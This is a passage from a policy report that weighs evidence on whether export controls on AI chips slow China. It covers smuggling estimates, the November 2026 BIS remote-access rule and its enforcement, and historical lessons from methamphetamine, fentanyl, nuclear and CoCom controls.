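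They then look at prices. Chinese imports linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged between $350,000 and $450,000 a server in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs. They estimate from such data that at least $11 billion of AI servers took these routes that year. Some of the expensive servers could be legal, however. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. At eight chips to a server and $400,000 a server, those would account for about $2 billion.

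Nanos and colleagues also estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. The gigawatt estimate rests partly on private data that the firm sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in response to a report of banned chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That is a poor description of the effect on China, though it could be true of Nvidia's sales, since $11 billion would be about 5 per cent of the more than $200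 billion in sales it made in its 2026 financial year.

The methods all put the trade at billions of dollars a year but agree on little else. The trade-data estimates also miss chips shipped under a false description and exclude renting.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted against renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies if the customers' ultimate parents are headquartered there. Officials decide on applications case by case.

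The rule controls the chip's delivery instead of the customer's access. BIS had long said that such access was not an export. The law firm Wiley observes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows this position without fully reversing it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 according to Latham & Watkins, would give BIS clear authority over access. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

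"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that BIS also uses for exports. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 330 of the faster B200s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore blocks the largest runs by a wide margin. But the same chips could repeat the additional training that DeepSeek gave R1 in about eight days, and they could run many copies of any published model.

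A customer could also spread its work across several operators. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked to share work, so ten unrelated operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. Training one large model this way would be inefficient because the chips could not exchange results quickly, but the split would hardly affect answering users' questions, which separate groups of chips can do independently.

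Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster explains that the duty also applies after chips are delivered. An operator that bought chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may then need a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.

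Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or suggest products, are exempt. This spares a common and fairly harmless use, but it will be difficult to enforce because the same chips can also train language models. BIS will have to rely on operators' reports and records.

The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and will probably need to if smugglers move to other countries, as precursor traffickers did when governments closed one source after another.

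Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license.

### Enforcement capacity and cost

Commerce issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though it is accepting them until 19 January 2027. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the agency that must enforce it was not its author.

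Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that Commerce has not published its evidence against each of the five countries. It also asks how much diversion new licences would stop that better enforcement of the old ones would not. The first objection is fair for Brazil, which appears in none of the cases or trade estimates above, but weaker for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The second is more serious because smugglers were already breaking the law, and shell companies that lie about their customers can also lie on new licence forms.

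BIS has few people to catch diversion. Its entire budget was about $191 million in 2024, around 4 per cent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia servers. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, officials also have to process licence applications from five countries and trace who owns data centres' customers. Unless Congress funds more staff, BIS may take longer to clear legitimate applications and still miss fraudulent ones.

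Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that, within weeks, Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Some of these projects presumably had no Chinese customers, and stopping them harms countries whose cooperation the United States needs. Part of that harm may end once BIS starts to grant licences.

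### Checks that chips do not yet have

| Check | Where governments use it | Nearest counterpart for AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of sellers | Drug precursors | None for resellers |
| Reports of suspicious orders | Drug precursors | Exporters must resolve red flags, but need not report an order they refuse |
| Shared refusals | Nuclear dual-use goods | The public Entity List, with no general exchange between sellers |
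| Notice to the importing government | Drug precursors | No general system |
| National declarations | Weapons chemicals | None |
| International inspection | Weapons chemicals, nuclear material | None |
| Checks after delivery | Nuclear material, some dual-use goods | BIS visits, and Nvidia's audits and location software |

The United States could adopt the first two checks by itself. Few companies resell AI servers in bulk, so registering them should be cheaper than registering chemical traders. Requiring sellers to report the orders they refuse would help when a shell company tries one seller after another. BIS could circulate the names of the refused buyers, so that competitors would also avoid the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves whom to refuse.

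Pre-export notification would take a little more diplomacy. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. Shipped in lots of 100 servers, they would require 170 notices over about three years, far fewer than the 34,000 a year that drug officials handle. The importing government could check whether the buyer had a building and a power connection large enough for the order, as drug officials compare an order with a country's medical needs. That check would have raised questions about OBON. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone re-exports American AI chips.

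However, importing governments may be less willing to help with chips than with fentanyl. They agree that fentanyl traffickers are criminals, but many see a data centre with Chinese tenants as a welcome investment. They would probably cooperate more readily against forged documents and fake importers than against Chinese customers as such.

Only the main producing and importing countries would need to take part in national declarations at first. If Taiwan, Malaysia and the United States each reported the serial numbers of the AI servers they sent and received, analysts would no longer have to infer smuggling from average prices. International inspection is much further off because China would have to accept it and no treaty yet sets rules for inspectors to enforce.

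Most of these checks cannot apply to model weights, because someone who downloads a file does not have to name an importer or a dispatch date. Companies that host models could still report suspicious customers to a government office, as sellers of precursors do. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in early 2026 would have been an obvious case to report.

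## Measured effects of input controls

Agencies that enforce control lists usually publish counts of refused shipments, seized chemicals and arrested smugglers. These counts are a poor guide to whether a control works, because a buyer who loses one shipment may obtain another. Researchers have to measure later effects, such as the street prices of drugs, hospital admissions or the years a state takes to build its first nuclear bomb.

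### Denial, delay, cost and displacement

A control on an input can affect the people it targets in four ways:

- Denial: they never get the harmful product.
- Delay: they get it later than they otherwise would.
- Higher cost: they get it on time but pay more, or get less for the same money.
- Displacement: they switch to another input, supplier or place.

Several of these effects can happen at once, since a buyer who has to switch suppliers usually loses some time or money. The result also depends on the period studied. If rivals need a year to replace a supplier that police shut down, a study that ends after six months may find denial, while one that covers only the third year may find no effect.

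### The 1995 action against two methamphetamine suppliers

The best evidence of a large effect comes from the United States. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared records, mostly from California, from before and after the shutdown.

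| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its earlier level within eighteen months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |
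| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent. The study found no evidence that property crime or violent crime fell substantially.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for these before-and-after differences, because the changes were sudden and very large, and hospitals, clinics and police recorded them separately. The recovery is harder to interpret, since other things in the drug market may have changed over eighteen months.

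A temporary effect can still be worthwhile. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over eighteen months, the action prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. But in a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and thought it might be hard to repeat for cocaine or heroin. Even in that concentrated market, other suppliers replaced the two companies within a year and a half.

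### Retail limits on cold medicines

Methamphetamine makers had already adapted to several federal laws, each time by switching to a source that the law did not yet cover. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and tightened the rules on larger sales of both chemicals in 1996, with an exception for blister packs. Many small laboratories ended up using cold medicines from shops.

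Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of these medicines. Most limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the packets out of reach, and many also required identification and a logbook of buyers. Because the states acted on different dates, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that had a law with states that did not have one yet, which separates the effect of the laws from nationwide changes in methamphetamine.

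The laws reduced the number of laboratories the police found by an estimated 36 per cent, and production capacity within a state by about 26 per cent. But the price hardly changed. It had averaged $49 a gram, and the estimated effects ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none of them statistically significant. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals did not change significantly either. Such tests would not show that a user had halved their intake, but a real shortage should have raised the price.

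The probable explanation is that Mexican producers made up the shortfall. According to DEA estimates that Dobkin and colleagues cite, the smaller domestic laboratories made only about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004. Cutting their output by 26 per cent would have removed about 9 per cent of the national supply, which would have been easy to replace. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste.

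DEA records show that reports of methamphetamine laboratories fell 59 per cent, from 17,834 in 2004 to 7,347 in 2006, according to The Washington Times (2007). That fall greatly overstates the effect of state pseudoephedrine laws, because it began before most states had acted. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that laboratory incidents fell through 2007 and then rose again as makers found new ways to obtain pseudoephedrine and to make the drug.

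Some states went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied one such law by comparing the state with a weighted combination of other states that had similar trends before the law. They too found fewer small laboratories and no evidence of an effect on price.

Mexico, the larger source of methamphetamine, announced in 2007 that it would prohibit imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and ban their use by 2009. Mexican production fell in 2007 and 2008, and many American markets ran short, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Pseudoephedrine* (2010). Mexican makers responded by switching to P-2-P, and later replaced it with a series of other precursors. Although controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had grown stricter over two decades, methamphetamine in the United States became cheaper and purer. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*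 reports that between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram in DEA purchases fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

### Fentanyl deaths since 2023

The fall in fentanyl deaths may prove a more lasting success, but it is much less certain that precursor controls caused it. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. The trend reversed in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues, Science, 2026) suggests that a major disruption of the illicit trade caused much of the fall, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

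The evidence is indirect because traffickers do not report how much they produce. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Seizures also fell, and people on a Reddit forum for fentanyl users posted about a "drought" much more often.

Canada provides the best argument for a cause outside the United States. Driscoll (2026) explains in *Study*, a University of Maryland article about the research, that deaths and signs of supply fell there at about the same time as in the United States, although the two countries have very different drug policies. A purely American policy is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause. The Canadian decline is weaker evidence against causes the two countries shared, such as the end of the pandemic.

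The link to China is the least certain part. Reuter and his colleagues had limited information about what the Chinese government did, and he told reporters only that "we thought we could make a case", according to Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026). The dates also weaken the case. China suspended drug cooperation with the United States in August 2022 and resumed it only in November 2023, after deaths had begun to fall. It put three more fentanyl precursors on its own control list in September 2024, and the international listing of 4-piperidone took effect that December. If Chinese action did cause the shortage, it was probably quiet enforcement of existing rules against producers and exporters, so the episode provides little evidence about the value of listing more chemicals.

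Critics also question whether lower purity caused the fall in deaths. Vangelov and her colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths from January 2019 to October 2024, so purity accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in deaths (0.37² ≈ 0.14). That is low for a main cause, though purity data are noisy and much else changed during the pandemic. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, which re-examines the claim for smaller areas, notes that deaths in some states peaked as early as 2021 and then declined gradually. A single shock in mid-2023 cannot explain those declines. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that dealers may have sold as many bags and pills as before, with less fentanyl in each. That is a fair objection to the word "shortage", but weaker bags could still save lives.

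There are several other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-term trend and killed many of the people most at risk, leaving fewer who could die later. The Cato Institute's *Overdose decline limits single cause explanations* reports that Burke and Jalal do not rule out a supply shock, but it gives more weight to safer drug use and to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar et al., 2026) shows that deaths in 2024 fell well below the trend, so a return to trend cannot be the whole explanation.

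Fewer people may also be using opioids. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a fall in the estimated number of Americans with opioid use disorder from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published in 2022 that predicted deaths would peak in 2023. The correct prediction is some evidence in the model's favor, but a slow fall in users does not explain why the powder became weaker. Reuter also helped write Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, which weighs five possible causes and finds it unlikely that either of the two policies it considers for reducing demand or the risk of death had a substantial effect.

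A supply disruption probably contributed to the fall in overdose deaths, since weaker fentanyl is hard to explain otherwise. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found less fentanyl in the urine of people starting treatment in Chicago, which is separate evidence of a disruption. It remains unclear how much the disruption contributed and how long the fall will last. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that overdose deaths from all drugs fell by another 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties. By then, the decline had lasted longer than the effect of the 1995 methamphetamine action. Nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids made from different precursors, have been appearing more often in toxicology reports.

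### Whether nuclear controls bought time

There have been too few nuclear programmes to use the statistical methods of drug research, so the evidence is mostly historical. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how twenty countries developed enrichment centrifuges. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department on non-proliferation, concluded that lack of access to technology once held states back but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s.

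Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has become no harder to build, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same. Existing controls would not have stopped the earlier programmes, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp therefore wants governments to work harder to reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

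This is a strong argument against relying on controls to deny states a weapon, but a weaker one against using them to cause delay. A state that can build one working centrifuge still has to make thousands and keep them running for years. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about seventeen years.

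Supplier controls began in the 1970s, so their timing fits the slowdown. But in the same period most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programs. Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management by governments that interfered with their own scientists.

Pakistan and Iran both used centrifuge designs that came from Khan, which makes them useful to compare. Pakistan began buying in Europe before most governments controlled the parts, and had working centrifuges within about three years of Khan's return. Iran bought designs and parts from his network in 1987, after the Zangger Committee had published its detailed list of centrifuge components. It did not announce that it had enriched uranium until April 2006. Controls probably account for some of those nineteen years, but Iran was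 also at war with Iraq until 1988 and lacked Khan's own experience of the European industry.

Libya's purchases also suggest that not every state could have built centrifuges at home. It paid Khan's network many millions of dollars and still had no operating enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. But Iraq showed in the 1980s that a state could go around the lists entirely. Alongside its work on centrifuges, it spent heavily on an older enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and largely declassified. That method was slow and expensive, and Iraq had not produced enough material for a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War.

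### The CoCom record

CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc is the closest precedent for using export controls to hold back a rival power. In 2025, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno studied its record as a guide to controls on China. They found that CoCom's lists grew, enforcement weakened and key technology still got through. Longer lists weaken enforcement because they bring more licence applications and leave officials less time for each.

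The best-known leak involved machine tools. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described a simpler model that CoCom allowed. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Critics replied that the submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and that an American spy ring had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them. So although the diversion was proven, nobody could measure how much the machines contributed to quieting the submarines.

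The Soviet lag in computing is the usual evidence that CoCom worked, but central planning must explain a good part of it, because Soviet factories were also bad at making civilian goods that no embargo covered. By the 1980s Soviet machines were many years behind Western ones, and the gap was widening. Soviet engineers had spent much of the 1970s copying an IBM design from 1964, which saved them effort but tied them to old technology. The embargo surely widened the gap by keeping out newer machines and the equipment to build them.

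Export controls also had economic costs for the countries that imposed them. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that they had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate covered national security controls generally, and economists could dispute its assumptions, but counts of stopped shipments leave these costs out.

### What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

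Chip controls have certainly not denied China advanced AI. The question is how far they have slowed Chinese developers or raised their costs.

The hardware gap between China and America is very large. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in June 2025. In November 2026 Epoch put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies nearly 1.2 million H100 equivalents there.

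Comparing two sites may understate China's computing power, which could be spread over many smaller data centres. Horinger is also easily large enough to train a powerful model. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former American entry for model weights, in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may sustain less than that in practice, so the run could take longer.

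Memory chips provide more direct evidence that the controls work. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI identifies this memory as the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total computing output roughly 200 times as large. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11-fold as Chinese manufacturers expand, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine-fold, which would leave an overall gap of about 100-fold. Chinese suppliers are slowly replacing the restricted memory, but Nvidia's progress offsets much of the gain.

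The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. It also warns that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland under licence by November, so the policy change has so far had a small part of that effect. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that some Chinese technology leaders have played down the prospect of overtaking the United States. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

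DeepSeek is also the main example cited against the controls, because it trained a leading model in spite of them. Its R1 model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2022 limits did not cover the H800 chips that DeepSeek used. The slower links between these chips did reduce the capacity left for computation. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (about 15 per cent) for moving data, although engineers using unrestricted chips would also have had to reserve some.

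DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is better evidence of adaptation to the later limits. In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but Chinese chips are also starting to be used for training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected such training to be possible at a higher cost, but thought Chinese developers would still prefer Western chips where they could get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones was unstable and poorly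 documented.

The evidence therefore suggests that the controls have raised costs and shifted some demand to domestic chips. It is harder to establish that they have caused delays. The Chinese developer who put the gap at three to six months was describing models, and that seems surprisingly small given the 100-fold gap in chip production. The gap in models is small partly because Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented chips, and get more from their hardware through distillation and published techniques. A chip shortage may affect how many customers a company can serve, or how many experiments it can run, long before it affects the scores of its best model.

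No study has yet separated the effects of the controls from these other influences or from the Chinese government's decisions. China was subsidising a domestic chip industry years before October 2022, and in 2026 it restricted imports of H200s that the US government was willing to license. A Chinese data centre may lack an American chip because the United States refused an export licence, China refused the import, or the buyer chose Huawei. American companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies, and would probably have led by some margin without any controls. The controls may have strengthened Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If so, they could help the United States for some years and harm it later.

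ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless sellers identify their customers. Better data would partly help, but even a complete count of chips would not show how many China would have had without the controls. Researchers who studied cold medicines could compare 35 states that acted on different dates. For the chip controls, researchers can study only China, and its access to chips changed with almost every revision of the rules.

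The American rule of January 2025 would have set different limits for different groups of countries, and researchers could have compared the effects, but BIS never enforced it. The rule of November 2026 allows a more limited comparison. If server imports fall in Malaysia and Thailand and rise in neighbours that the new licence requirement does not cover, analysts will be able to estimate how much of the trade has moved there.
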